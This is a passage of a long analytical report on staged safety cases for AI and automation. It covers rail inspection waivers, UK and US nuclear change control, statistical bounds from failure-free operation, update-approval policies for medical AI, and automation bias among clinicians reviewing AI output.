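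National accident figures have the same problem. Track-caused derailments fell from 4,780 in 1978 to 382 in 2020, and the Federal Railroad Administration partly credits automated inspection used alongside human inspection. The railroad association says that track-caused accidents reached a record low in 2025, but the industry-wide waiver did not exist until that December. These figures support using both methods together. The agency says that data from a railroad that has not reduced human inspections cannot show that reducing them is safe.

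BNSF did reduce human inspections, so its experience is more relevant. A letter from Congressman Crawford (2022) quotes the agency's reasons for the 2021 waiver, including that the number of defects found by human inspectors had stayed consistent. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the number could stay the same while the danger increased. If 100 joint bars crack on a route each year, and inspectors always find a cracked one on their next visit, they will record about 100 a year whether they come twice a week or twice a month. But with twice-monthly visits, trains will run over each cracked joint for about a week on average, instead of less than two days.

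The railroads' best reply is that inspectors who spend less time on routine patrols can examine switches and joints more carefully. Norfolk Southern reported improvements during its test even in things the automated system could not detect, according to Railway Supply's *Automated railroad track inspections reshape safety rules*. More thorough inspection could explain this. But if the company measured improvement by the number of defects inspectors reported, that number could also have fallen because they inspected less often and missed some defects.

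Frequent human inspection can fail. In 2021 an Amtrak passenger train derailed on BNSF track near Joplin, Montana, killing three people. The Independent's *Rail regulators accused of ignoring safety recommendations after shocking number of accidents* reports that accident investigators partly blamed worn rail and other track defects, which the inspector had probably missed because of his workload. Fewer routine patrols could give such an inspector more time, unless the railroad then assigned each inspector more track.

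A fair test would use similar stretches of track, all with monthly geometry runs. The agency would randomly assign each stretch to human inspection either once or twice a week. Inspectors who did not know the schedule would then walk both groups on surprise visits and record every bad tie, joint and switch and how serious it was. These inspectors should be independent, because the railroads' own counts depend on how often their staff look. The test should also count derailments by cause, but they are probably too rare to settle the question alone.

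The new waiver will provide some of this evidence. Railroads must keep the same routes in the waiver for a year, state how much they have reduced human inspections, and report the defects found by each method. But the railroads choose the routes, and they will probably choose track in good condition because they have to stay within the defect limits. Good results on that track would not show that worse track can do without the second inspection. The agency plans to consider further reductions after the first year.

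## Staged safety cases and AI in nuclear plants

A British nuclear operator's safety case covers the plant's whole life, from the first design to the clearing of the site, so the operator has to plan further ahead than American railroads, which cut back human inspection one waiver at a time. The operator writes this staged safety case in parts, and each part must be accepted before the next stage may begin.

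The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) attaches 36 standard conditions to site licences and reprints them in its *Licence condition handbook* (2017). It also publishes the guides its inspectors use to judge whether operators meet the conditions, including *Safety cases* (June 2026). These documents describe what operators should do but give no figures on how often they do it.

### From design to operation

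| Stage | Typical safety report | What the operator has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Early design | Preliminary safety report | The main hazards are known and the plant can in principle be built and run safely |
| Before construction | Pre-construction report | The detailed design meets the safety objectives |
| Before operation | Commissioning and pre-operational reports | The plant as built meets the safety criteria and its safety systems work |
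| Operation | Station safety case | Risks stay acceptably low as the plant ages and changes |
| After shutdown | Post-operational and decommissioning cases | The remaining hazards are under control |

The first report consists mostly of intentions, while the operational one needs full evidence. Each must also take later stages into account, because some mistakes are hard to undo. Before construction starts, for example, ONR wants confidence that the layout of the buildings will not rule out safe operation later. The operator must also record any assumption that later stages depend on. It may carry an unresolved problem into the next stage if it justifies doing so and has a plan to fix it. Operators can abuse this flexibility, and ONR lists putting off easy fixes to an action plan with uncertain dates as one sign of a poor safety case.

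ONR can make the boundary between two stages a hold point, which the operator may not pass without ONR's consent. The licence conditions on construction, commissioning, modification and decommissioning all give ONR this power. ONR therefore chooses which stages to control itself and leaves the others to the operator's own procedures. Like Utah's first agreement with Doctronic, the conditions set no numerical pass mark, but they do require documents that justify the safety of the work.

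Once the plant is running, condition 23 turns the safety case's limits into operating rules that staff must follow at all times. If the imaginary general practice worked under this condition, "a doctor reads every draft before it goes out" could be an operating rule. If a doctor then cleared eighty drafts in ten minutes, the practice would have to report and investigate it.

### Sorting changes by the harm they could do

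Condition 22 covers changes to an existing plant and defines modifications very broadly. According to ONR's April 2026 guide, *LC22*, they include new procedures, temporary workarounds and changes to safety-related software. Moving a doctor's review from the morning to the evening would count, even if the software stayed the same.

The operator sorts each modification by its significance for safety. The guide describes four typical categories.

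| Category | What a badly planned or executed change could do | ONR's usual part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or A | Substantially increase radiological risk, possibly beyond the site | Approves in advance |
| 2 or B | Cause a significant but less serious increase, mainly on the site | Is informed |
| 3 or C | Cause only a minor hazard within a building | Normally none |
| 4 or D | Have no effect on nuclear safety | None |

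Inspectors should check that operators choose the category by assuming that no safety system works and nobody intervenes. Boeing instead counted on pilots to react quickly when it rated the hazard from MCAS. Under ONR's approach, the prescription tool would be classed by the ten wrong approvals it produces per 1,000 requests, not by the one the doctor misses. Some operators may take limited credit for existing protection, but only if the change clearly doesn't affect it.

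An operator could try to avoid scrutiny by dividing a large change into small ones. ONR tells inspectors to look for this and check that the operator has assessed the overall effect of changes made in sequence, if necessary in a "master" proposal covering them all. The operator also keeps a register of current and planned modifications. However, the operator classifies the changes itself and inspectors examine only a sample, which weakens these safeguards.

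Two other conditions address failures like those on the railways and in Utah. Condition 36 requires operators to classify and justify changes to their organisation or staffing that may affect safety, and lets ONR halt them. Railtrack would have struggled to justify its loss of engineers under such a review. Condition 13 requires a nuclear safety committee of at least seven people, including someone independent of the operation. An operator that intends to reject the committee's advice must tell ONR and give reasons. In Utah, by contrast, the medical board learned of the prescribing pilot only after it had started.

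### Reviewing the whole plant

Even if every modification passes, the plant can become very different from the one described in the original safety case. Condition 15 therefore requires periodic review, which ONR expects at least every ten years unless the operator has a strong reason to wait longer. The operator compares the plant with current standards, checks its physical condition, and considers the combined effect of changes in staffing and organisation. It then has to justify operation until the next review. If it can't, it needs an adequate case for the time being and a plan for a safe shutdown.

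Periodic review, which compares a plant with current standards, is more likely to reveal a long series of small departures than judging each step against the last, as Alaska Airlines did. But it is slow. In ONR's example timetable, planning is complete two years before the operator submits the review, and the last improvements are finished three years after submission.

ONR's *LC 15* adds that ONR rarely uses its formal powers under this condition and regulates most reviews through the operator's own arrangements. This can work, but only if the operator is competent and the inspector is well informed.

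### The American rule on changes

A US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rule, 10 CFR 50.59, determines which changes to a nuclear plant need the agency's prior approval. Changes are assessed against the final safety analysis report, which describes the plant and the accidents its designers considered. An operator can make a change without prior approval if it neither alters the technical specifications in the licence nor meets any of eight criteria. The first criterion, according to eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, is "more than a minimal increase" in how often an accident already analysed would occur.

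The NRC adopted this wording in a revision published in the Federal Register (1999). The older rule had required operators to get approval for any change that might increase the probability or consequences of an accident, however small the increase. The current rule sets no numerical threshold for "minimal", which leaves room for engineering judgement.

In a hypothetical plant, four steam generators carry heat away from the reactor. Each gets its water through a valve with its own analogue controller. The safety report covers the case where one valve opens fully by mistake, letting in too much cold water, which cools the reactor and raises its power. The operator wants to replace all four controllers with digital ones that run the same software.

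| Would the change cause... | Digital controllers |
|---|---|
| more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an analysed accident? | No, if tests show that they fail less often |
| more than a minimal increase in the likelihood of an equipment malfunction? | No, for the same reason |
| more than a minimal increase in the consequences of an analysed accident? | No, one open valve has the same effect as before |
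| more than a minimal increase in the consequences of an analysed malfunction? | No, for the same reason |
| a new type of accident? | No, the report already covers excess water |
| a malfunction with a new result? | Yes, one software fault could open all four valves |
| a breach or change of a design limit for the fuel or another barrier to radiation? | Unknown until engineers calculate the effect of four open valves |
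| a departure from the report's methods of calculation? | No, if engineers use the same methods |

A "yes" to any one criterion is enough to require a licence amendment, so the operator needs one even though each new controller is more reliable than the old one. The operator could instead change the design, for instance by limiting how far the valves can open together, and go through the criteria again. An average failure rate would not have revealed the problem, because the danger comes from four failures happening at once.

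### How far small American changes add up

Under the rule, an operator compares each change with the safety report "as updated", which includes the operator's earlier changes, so the baseline moves. The NRC's newer Part 53 rules, reproduced by CustomsMobile, take the same approach and count changes made since the last formal update. Suppose an operator treated any increase in accident frequency of up to 10 per cent as minimal. Eight successive increases of 10 per cent would more than double the frequency, though none would have needed approval on that ground.

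Other parts of the rule limit this. Operators cannot change the technical specifications or the design limits for the fuel without the NRC's approval, however small the steps, so these limits work like the visible boundary that Rasmussen recommended. Part 53 also has a criterion for a more than minimal loss of defence in depth, the use of several independent layers of protection.

The NRC can also review changes that operators have already made without its approval. According to guidance from the NRC (2001), operators must keep a written evaluation explaining why each change needed no approval, and send the NRC a summary of these changes at least every 24 months. The FDA receives less than this when a device maker decides that an update needs no new submission. But a change that should have had approval could be in service for two years before the NRC reads about it.

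### Where AI stands in nuclear plants

AI has entered nuclear plants through office work. In November 2024 Pacific Gas and Electric announced that staff at Diablo Canyon, its California plant, would use a generative AI tool from the company Atomic Canyon to search the plant's documents. The tool controls no equipment, but it could still affect safety. If an engineer relied on it while working through the eight criteria and it missed an old assumption about the valves, the evaluation might be wrong.

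Regulators are already preparing for larger roles for AI. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) describes an international project on AI that monitors a plant in real time. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) spent seven months studying possible uses with other regulators and nuclear companies, and published the results in *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026). One stated aim was to move gradually from uses with low autonomy and little safety significance to uses with more autonomy and greater safety significance. ONR was therefore planning the kind of stepwise expansion that happened elsewhere by accident or under commercial pressure.

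None of the systems in these projects performs a safety function in an operating plant. ONR found only limited examples of AI in operational use anywhere, particularly in support of safety-related functions, so a few such uses may exist.

British, Canadian and American regulators agreed on general principles in 2024. As ONR summarises them, developers should apply existing engineering principles, consider human and organisational factors, design the surrounding system carefully, manage the AI throughout its life, and document the argument for its safety. The paper also sorts uses by how autonomous the AI is and how serious its failure would be. These principles help frame a safety case, but they set no standard for how much evidence is enough.

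### Three proposed jobs

Weld inspection is the closest of ONR's examples to a safety-critical role. A radiographer now examines X-ray images for flaws that could let radioactive material leak. Under the proposal, AI would examine the images first, and the radiographer would review every image in which it found a serious defect but only a periodic sample of those it cleared. As with sampling in the general practice, most of the defects the AI missed would be in images that nobody reviews.

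The target is the current industry standard, a 90 per cent probability of detecting serious defects, shown with 95 per cent confidence. Even a system that misses nothing must be tested on at least 29 flawed welds to meet it, because a system that detected only 90 per cent of flaws would still have nearly a 5 per cent chance of finding all 29. Manufacturers rarely produce flawed welds, so developers may need artificial images. ONR also reports that the team trained and tested its models only on images with defects. These tests cannot directly measure how often the AI would reject a sound weld.

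At Sellafield, a large nuclear site in north-west England, one proposed tool would use the shape of falling drops of radioactive sludge to estimate how runny the sludge is. It would advise staff how far to fill a waste container, and a qualified person would decide. The preliminary target is to classify at least two of every three drops correctly. A target this low may be acceptable because an error would at first affect only the advice.

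Another tool would pick out particular items of waste for sorting, a job people now do by eye. The manual process has sent no waste to the wrong place, and the aim is to maintain that record. The AI currently detects about 80 per cent of the items. A conventional radiation detector then checks the items it identifies, which should catch false alarms. As described, the detector would not check items the AI had missed, so one that scanned all the waste would give better protection.

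ONR found no fundamental reason why these ideas could not fit the existing rules, but the work consisted of workshops and mock safety cases rather than trials on a working site. It also reported that the discussions explored more ambitious uses than the companies had first proposed. As in Utah, there is some tension when a regulator encourages ambition and later judges the result. As a safeguard, ONR will have a separate team assess any real application.

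According to the findings, an operator that moves an AI system to a new use must also reassess its safety case, even if the function is similar. The operator should start with stricter controls and relax them only when experience shows they are unnecessary. ONR also summarises research it commissioned, including NCC Group's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026). Researchers have not yet found a suitable way to assure AI whose failure would have serious consequences, though AI could work in many roles alongside conventional technology.

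### Safety cases that monitor their own assumptions

ONR's mock safety cases included a claim that the AI would continue to meet its requirements. Testing before installation cannot prove this, because the data may change. For instance, a new X-ray machine might produce images unlike those the weld software was trained on.

A dynamic safety case deals with this by linking its assumptions to measurements taken during operation. Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed the approach in 2015. For the weld software, a monitor could compare each new image with the training images. If a new image differed from them by more than a set amount, the operator would treat the claim about detection as unproven, and radiographers would go back to reading every image until someone had retested the software. In the general practice, a monitor could record how long each draft stayed open before the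 doctor sent it.

Such monitors can detect only what they measure. A draft may stay open for a minute while the doctor answers the phone, and an image can pass the monitor's checks even though the AI has missed a crack in it. People would still need to check a random sample of the AI's work, and someone must act on the monitor's warnings.

Dynamic safety cases remain largely unproven in nuclear power. Both ONR's project and the international project on plant monitoring used mock cases, so neither shows that a live safety case would detect a failing assumption in time.

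### The Nimrod Review

The most damaging criticism of safety cases comes from military aviation. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft was lost over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer who led an independent review published in 2009, found the aircraft's safety case badly flawed. ONR reproduces his general criticisms as a warning to its inspectors.

Haddon-Cave described long safety cases that outside consultants had written with little knowledge of the equipment. The consultants set out to argue that an aircraft was safe instead of looking for ways it might be unsafe. Auditors checked the process but not the substance. Operators at the Nimrod's base did not know that the original safety case existed, and it was fully accessible from only one computer terminal, at a manufacturer's site.

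Staging does not fix these faults, and it could add paperwork, because an operator can write a poor report for each stage instead of one for the whole plant. ONR says that the people who run the plant should help write the case, that the operator should understand it well enough to take responsibility for it, and that independent reviewers should challenge it. This advice is sensible, but a site needs people with the time and knowledge to follow it.

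AI could make the problem worse by making long documents easier to produce. A new passage in the June 2026 guide requires a safety case to show clearly where AI helped to draft text, build arguments or carry out analysis. The operator must make sure the material is fit for its purpose. ONR describes these as initial expectations, in line with its broader policy (ONR, 2024).

### Whether the method is too slow for software

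Software companies often release monthly updates, and a supplier on that schedule would issue 120 versions between reviews held ten years apart. If each version needed the regulator's consent, nobody could keep up. Delay can also make workers less safe, since the sorting tool might spare them from handling radioactive waste.

Most changes never reach ONR, which weakens the objection. An update to a document search tool would normally belong in one of the lower categories, where the operator's own checks are enough. ONR also accepts that not every change to an AI system requires complete retesting, and suggests that operators set out in advance how to judge which changes do, much as a device maker does in a PCCP. The models in ONR's project do not learn after training, so the operator can decide when to install a new version.

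However, every update to AI that controlled a reactor's protection system could fall into the highest category, which would make monthly updates impractical. That is a good reason to keep such software fixed or to leave the function to conventional equipment.

Cost is a more serious problem for smaller organisations. A nuclear site employs specialists to classify changes and challenge safety cases, while many general practices in England cannot supply even one clinical safety officer. A practice could still adopt the cheaper parts of the method by classifying each change to its prescription tool as if no doctor would catch the errors, treating a series of related changes as one, and writing down what would make it go back to reading every draft.

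## How much a safe stage proves about the next one

Utah's prescribing pilots move to lighter human review after a set number of cases. A good record over those cases supports a claim about the safety of the next stage, and statistical methods can quantify that claim. The claim is usually weaker than the record suggests, and it depends on assumptions that may not hold when the AI's role changes.

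### Counting cases without failures

Suppose a new prescription tool drafts 250 replies and a doctor finds nothing wrong with any of them. The tool may still make errors. If its true error rate were 1.2 per cent, each draft would have a 98.8 per cent chance of being right, so the chance of 250 correct drafts in a row would be 0.988 to the power of 250, or about 5 per cent. With a higher error rate, the chance would be even lower. Statisticians therefore call 1.2 per cent the 95 per cent upper bound on the error rate. For n independent cases without a failure, the bound is roughly 3/n.

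The rule applies to any kind of failure, but for rare failures it requires a very large amount of failure-free operation. Strigini (2021) cites a calculation by the research organisation RAND that an autonomous car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its fatality rate is no higher than about one per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

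Legion Health, whose AI renews psychiatric prescriptions in Utah, is allowed up to four disagreements with doctors in its first 250 requests and up to nine in the next 1,000. Allowing disagreements raises the upper bound on the true disagreement rate at each stage.

| Result | Observed rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 failures in 250 | 0% | 1.2% |
| 0 failures in 1,250 | 0% | 0.24% |
| 4 disagreements in 250 | 1.6% | 3.6% |
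| 9 disagreements in 1,000 | 0.9% | 1.6% |

A system with a true disagreement rate of 3 per cent would have about a one in eight chance of passing Legion's first test. It would almost certainly fail the second, but doctors check the 1,000 decisions in that test only after they take effect, and they would have rejected about 30 of them.

### Why disagreement is not harm

These bounds apply to disagreement. As with Doctronic's pilot, the rate of harm could be lower, because a disagreement may be harmless, or higher, because the doctor and the AI can agree and both be wrong.

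Developers of autonomous vehicles have a similar measure, the number of disengagements, or times a human driver takes over from the software. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, argue against basing safety decisions on the trend in disengagements. A falling rate could mean that the software has improved, or that drivers have become slower to step in.

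Severe harms can be too rare for a pilot to reveal. If one renewal in 10,000 caused a fatal reaction, there would be an 88 per cent chance of no deaths in 1,250 renewals. A service that then handled a million renewals a year would cause about 100 deaths a year. Some harms also appear only after a stage has ended, as interval cancers do in breast screening.

### How small losses add up

Regulators allow a new version to be worse than the old one by up to a set margin, because no finite test could prove that it is exactly as good. If they compare each version only with the one before it, small losses can add up over successive versions, which is known as bio-creep.

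A developer might have software that detects 90 per cent of cancers, and allow each new version to score up to 2 percentage points lower than the version it is tested against. If the developer tests each version against the last, and each loses the full 2 points, sensitivity will fall to 80 per cent after five new versions. The fifth will miss twice as many cancers as the original, though every version passed its test. If the developer tests each version against the original, none with a true sensitivity below 88 per cent can pass, apart from errors in the test itself.

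Testing against the original has a weakness too, because it does not protect improvements. If the third version reached 95 per cent, the fourth could drop to 88 and still pass.

### Six approval policies

In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019), Feng, Emerson and Simon simulated both problems and compared six policies for approving updates to diagnostic software, allowing a margin of 5 points each on sensitivity and specificity. Two strict policies compared each update with earlier approved versions, not just the latest or the original. They also kept a budget for wrong approvals, so that frequent testing would not let bad updates through by luck. One of them enlarged its budget whenever an update proved better than the previous benchmark.

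| Policy | Final sensitivity, updates slowly worsening | Final sensitivity, updates alternately improving and worsening | Average sensitivity, updates steadily improving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve no updates | 78.8% | 69.7% | 68.2% |
| Approve every update | Not reported | 71.1% | 79.0% |
| Compare with the latest version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| Compare with the original | 77.9% | 74.9% | 77.9% |
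| Strict, fixed budget | 77.8% | 79.9% | 75.3% |
| Strict, budget grows | 77.7% | 79.9% | 75.7% |

In the first simulation, the developer kept submitting updates that made one measure 2.5 points worse and the other 1.25 points better, alternating which measure got worse. When each update was compared with the latest version, about nine passed, and both measures fell by about 7 points. The loss was only about 1 point under the other policies that included a test.

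Comparing each update with the original version worked poorly when updates alternately improved and worsened the software. This policy let through about 42 updates, many of them worse than versions already in use. The software never fell far below the original, but it lost much of its earlier improvement. Comparing each update with the latest version worked well in this case, so the same policy can be safe or unsafe depending on what the developer submits.

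The strict policies did well in both cases, but they were slow to approve good updates. When every update was a real improvement, average sensitivity under the strict policies was 1 to 2 points lower than under the policy of comparing each update with the latest version. Feng and colleagues write that the final versions under that policy and one strict policy differed by 4 per cent, but their table gives 80.2 per cent for both. The drawback therefore seems to be a delay in reaching the better software.

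Feng and colleagues concede that no strict policy can limit errors indefinitely without blocking many good updates. They suggest that experts examine the software thoroughly every couple of years, with an automatic policy in between. Nuclear operators similarly combine routine change control with periodic reviews, though these are up to ten years apart.

### When the patients change

The strict policies rely on a stable patient population. In one simulation, Feng and colleagues varied conditions so that the better of two versions at one time could be the worse at another. The strict policy with a fixed budget ended with a sensitivity of 63 per cent, compared with 77 per cent for the unchanged original, because bad updates had looked good when they were tested. Averaged over the whole run, the gap was about 2.5 points.

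*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) describes a method that adapts the approval policy over time. The method runs several policies side by side and gives more weight to those whose approved versions have recently made fewer errors. It can also decline to give a prediction, for a fixed penalty. In four simulations, the best fixed policy depended on how the population changed, but the adaptive method with the widest choice of policies matched or beat the best fixed policy each time.

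Feng also tried the method on ten years of records from more than 40,000 intensive-care patients, using software that predicted deaths in hospital. When the software stayed unchanged, its average error score rose from 0.08 to 0.10. Approving every quarterly update without testing it gave the best average score, 0.075, and the adaptive method scored about 0.08. Leaving software unchanged can therefore make it less accurate. Feng still considers untested approval too risky. These records showed only slow change, partly because the hospital shifted the dates to protect patients' privacy.

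Abstention is useful only if someone else can do the work when the software gives no answer. The method also needs the true outcome for every case it learns from. Hospitals know which patients died on the ward, but a general practice may never learn that a renewed drug caused a fall at home.

### Starting with evidence from before the pilot

The 3/n rule leaves out everything assessors know before the first case. Bayesian statistics can include this knowledge by starting with a probability for every possible failure rate and updating those probabilities as results come in. But few assessors could justify such a detailed starting belief, and the answer depends heavily on that belief when there are few or no failures to learn from.

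Conservative Bayesian inference uses only the prior beliefs an assessor can defend and finds the least favourable conclusion consistent with them. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, an assessor is 90 per cent sure, before any road test, that a car's fatality rate is at most a hundredth of a human driver's. The least favourable assumption for the remaining 10 per cent is that the car is only just worse than the acceptable limit, because such a car is the hardest to tell from an acceptable one.

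The odds in the car's favour therefore start at 9 to 1, and 95 per cent confidence requires 19 to 1. The clean miles have to improve the odds by a factor of about 2.1, which takes 69 million miles instead of the 275 million in the RAND calculation. Most of this reduction comes from the initial 90 per cent confidence. By the same formula, an assessor who starts at 50 per cent needs about 273 million miles, almost as many as in the RAND calculation. A hospital that used this method would need to show where its initial confidence came from, for example from tests of a simple safeguard that blocks dangerous drug combinations.

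### Enlarging the service step by step

Confidence bootstrapping uses this reasoning to decide how far to expand. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) explains it with aircraft. An airliner type may make 100 million flights or more over its lifetime, but a test programme may include only about 1,000. To begin with, regulators need confidence only in the first six months of flights with a small fleet. If those months pass without a failure, they can use that record to judge the next six months with a larger fleet.

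*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) applies the approach to autonomous vehicles. Early operation is limited enough to keep the risk acceptable while evidence for expansion builds up.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that a general practice has good reason to be 90 per cent sure that its prescription tool has no fault that could kill a patient, but does not know how often such a fault would cause a death. After 1,000 replies without a death, the chance that the next 1,000 will also be free of deaths is at least 97 per cent, even on the least favourable assumption about how often the fault would kill. For the next 10,000, that minimum falls to 93 per cent, little better than the original 90. The evidence therefore supports doubling the service much better than expanding it tenfold.

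Without the initial 90 per cent confidence, the calculation guarantees nothing about even the next 1,000. A successful pilot therefore cannot replace a safety argument made before it starts. The first patients also bear the risk that this confidence was misplaced.

### Koopman and Wagner's case for deployment

Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, argue that only large-scale use can remove the uncertainty about a self-driving car's safety, but that this uncertainty is a reason not to allow it. They would let developers deploy without conclusive proof if the best available evidence suggests that the car will be safe enough and the developer has firmly committed to reducing the remaining uncertainty.

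They set four requirements: as much testing and simulation as practicable, sound engineering, feedback from operation, and a strong safety culture. The feedback must include near misses, which should be more common than crashes and so reveal problems sooner. In the general practice, a near miss might be a pharmacist noticing an unsafe prescription before the patient takes it away.

Using near misses as evidence is a realistic response to the problem of rare harms, since a pilot of 250 patients could contain several near misses and no injuries. But near misses help only if they have the same causes as the serious failures and someone reports them. Koopman and Wagner give no numerical rule for when the expected safety is good enough, and an outsider can't easily verify a company's safety culture. They warn developers against one likely abuse, which is accepting low initial quality on the argument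 that later updates will fix it.

### Records that hide the type of failure

Even a cautious calculation can mislead if the records lack detail. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a safety monitor that can fail either by stepping in unnecessarily or by missing a danger. As long as the monitor never fails, the assessor loses nothing by using a log that doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of failure.

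Salako and Muhammad calculated how many further correct decisions a monitor would need after one failure to restore an assessor's confidence to 95 per cent. In some cases, the number was about 1,000 times larger when the assessor took the type of failure into account. If the assessor also could not rule out that a good monitor almost never fails in that way, no number of correct decisions was enough. The failure was then strong evidence that the monitor was not a good one, which an assessor could not have learned from a log that recorded only "failure".

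These are worst cases for a monitor with a target of about one failure in nine billion decisions, so the factor of 1,000 does not apply to hospitals, but the general problem does. Legion's threshold is a single agreement rate, so an unsafe renewal and an unnecessary referral to a doctor count equally.

Salako and Muhammad also examined what happens when cases may not be independent. The confidence that can be guaranteed rises at first with each correct decision, but starts to fall after a very long run without errors, because the run may only mean that conditions stayed easy. A practice that renewed the same stable patients' prescriptions every month would have this problem.

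### The assumptions and the four kinds of step

An assessor who uses a clean record from one stage as evidence that the next will be safe normally assumes that the conditions and the system stay the same and that people notice failures. Each of the four kinds of step violates at least one of these assumptions.

| Step | Same conditions? | Same system? | Failures noticed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less human review | Usually | The software is the same, but its combination with a reviewer is not | Fewer, or later |
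| New function | No, the task is different | Usually not | Only if reviewers know what the new errors look like |
| New population or setting | No | Yes, if nobody changes the software | Perhaps not, if the errors are unfamiliar |
| New version | Yes, if the patients and setting stay the same | No | Yes, if review stays the same and catches the new errors |

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much evidence from an old setting still counts in a new one. In its example, an autonomous car moves from winter to summer driving in the same city, and assessors are 90 per cent confident that summer is no more dangerous. A record of 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure then replaces about 120 summer ones. More winter driving adds less and less, because it can't remove the doubt about whether summer is as safe. The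 method would be of little help to a practice that took on a care home, where patients are frailer and the assessors would have no reason to expect equal or lower risk.

Strictly, each new version needs its own count. A practice that handles 250 requests a month and updates its tool monthly can never get below the 1.2 per cent bound using the current version's record alone. The practice could also rely on earlier versions' records if tests showed that the new version was no worse, but would then have to guard against bio-creep. A new function has no record, since 1,000 correct refusals and approvals do not show that the tool can choose a dose.

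When only human review is reduced, the old record still shows how often the software makes mistakes, but not how many reach patients. After 250 drafts without an error, the upper bound on the software's error rate is 1.2 per cent. If doctors catch nine errors in ten before replies are sent, the upper bound on the rate of errors reaching patients is 0.12 per cent, but it rises to 1.2 per cent once the tool sends replies before review.

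The practice also learns more slowly after cutting review. If doctors read a random tenth of the replies, the practice has to send 10,000 to gain as much evidence as it used to get from 1,000. Even doctors who read every reply may miss some failures. If they notice only half, the upper bound on the failure rate after 250 apparently clean cases doubles to 2.4 per cent.

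## Human reviewers and the drift of accountability

The imaginary general practice's safety case assumed that doctors would catch nine in ten wrong drafts. In the experiment closest to that job, Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 American primary care doctors 18 patient messages, each with an AI draft reply. Four of the drafts contained errors. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the doctors caught a third of the faulty drafts on average, and that only one doctor dealt with all four. According to Epocrates, 35 to 45 per cent of the faulty drafts went out unedited. Yet 90 per cent of the doctors considered the drafts trustworthy.

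At that miss rate, nearly seven of the practice's ten wrong approvals per 1,000 requests would reach patients, but its safety case allows fewer than two. Doctors may check prescriptions more carefully than messages, and a simulation with 20 doctors is too small to be conclusive. But more than one in five of the test drafts contained an error, compared with one in 100 at the practice, and people tend to miss rare errors more often than common ones.

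### Experiments on automation bias

Researchers usually measure automation bias by giving clinicians wrong advice. In a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated about 80 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent. Part of each gap probably reflects help from the correct suggestions, and a real product that was wrong 30 per cent of the time would soon lose its users' trust.

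Experience protected readers more in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, where nine readers looked for bulging arteries on brain scans. Inexperienced readers rated the scans clean in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only seven when the AI falsely marked an aneurysm on the same scans. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings in both conditions.

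Training may not be enough to keep human reviewers from accepting an AI's errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six written cases, with optional advice from ChatGPT. Half of them received advice with deliberate errors in three cases, and they scored 73.3 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for the doctors who received sound advice. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course helped.

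Citations can mislead reviewers too. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested CORA, a system that answers dermatology questions and cites its sources. Each of 46 doctors answered 16 questions alone, then saw CORA's answer and judged whether the sources supported it. When the doctor was right and CORA was wrong, doctors kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases where they saw no support in the sources, but in only eight of 23 where a source seemed to support CORA. These numbers are small, and the cases with apparent support may have been harder. Still, the doctors checked the sources, as a conscientious reviewer should, and often gave up a correct answer anyway.

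### Two ways to count the harm

Automation bias can look rare when measured across all decisions but common when measured only across cases where the AI was wrong. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists adopted a harmful error from the AI in 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2 per cent. But the AI was wrong in only 120 of those observations, so pathologists adopted its error in 10 per cent of the cases where they could have. With CORA, doctors changed a right answer to a wrong one in 3 per cent of all decisions, but in 35 per cent of those where they were initially right and CORA was wrong.

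A safety case needs a figure for the share of the AI's errors that reviewers miss, because it estimates the errors that get through by multiplying the AI's errors by that share. Overall accuracy after review can't replace this figure, because it rises whenever the AI improves, even if reviewers become no better at catching the remaining errors.

### People and AI together

AI advice helped the doctors in Chanda's study on average. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent, and they corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong. Improvements also outnumbered losses in the lung study.

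It is less clear whether the doctor adds anything to the AI. By the counts Chanda and colleagues report, the doctors would have scored 87.5 per cent if they had copied CORA every time, about five points more than they did. If they had accepted all its correct answers and resisted all its wrong ones, they would have reached 94 per cent. The pair could therefore have done better than either alone, but the doctors rejected too many of CORA's correct answers and accepted too many of its wrong ones.

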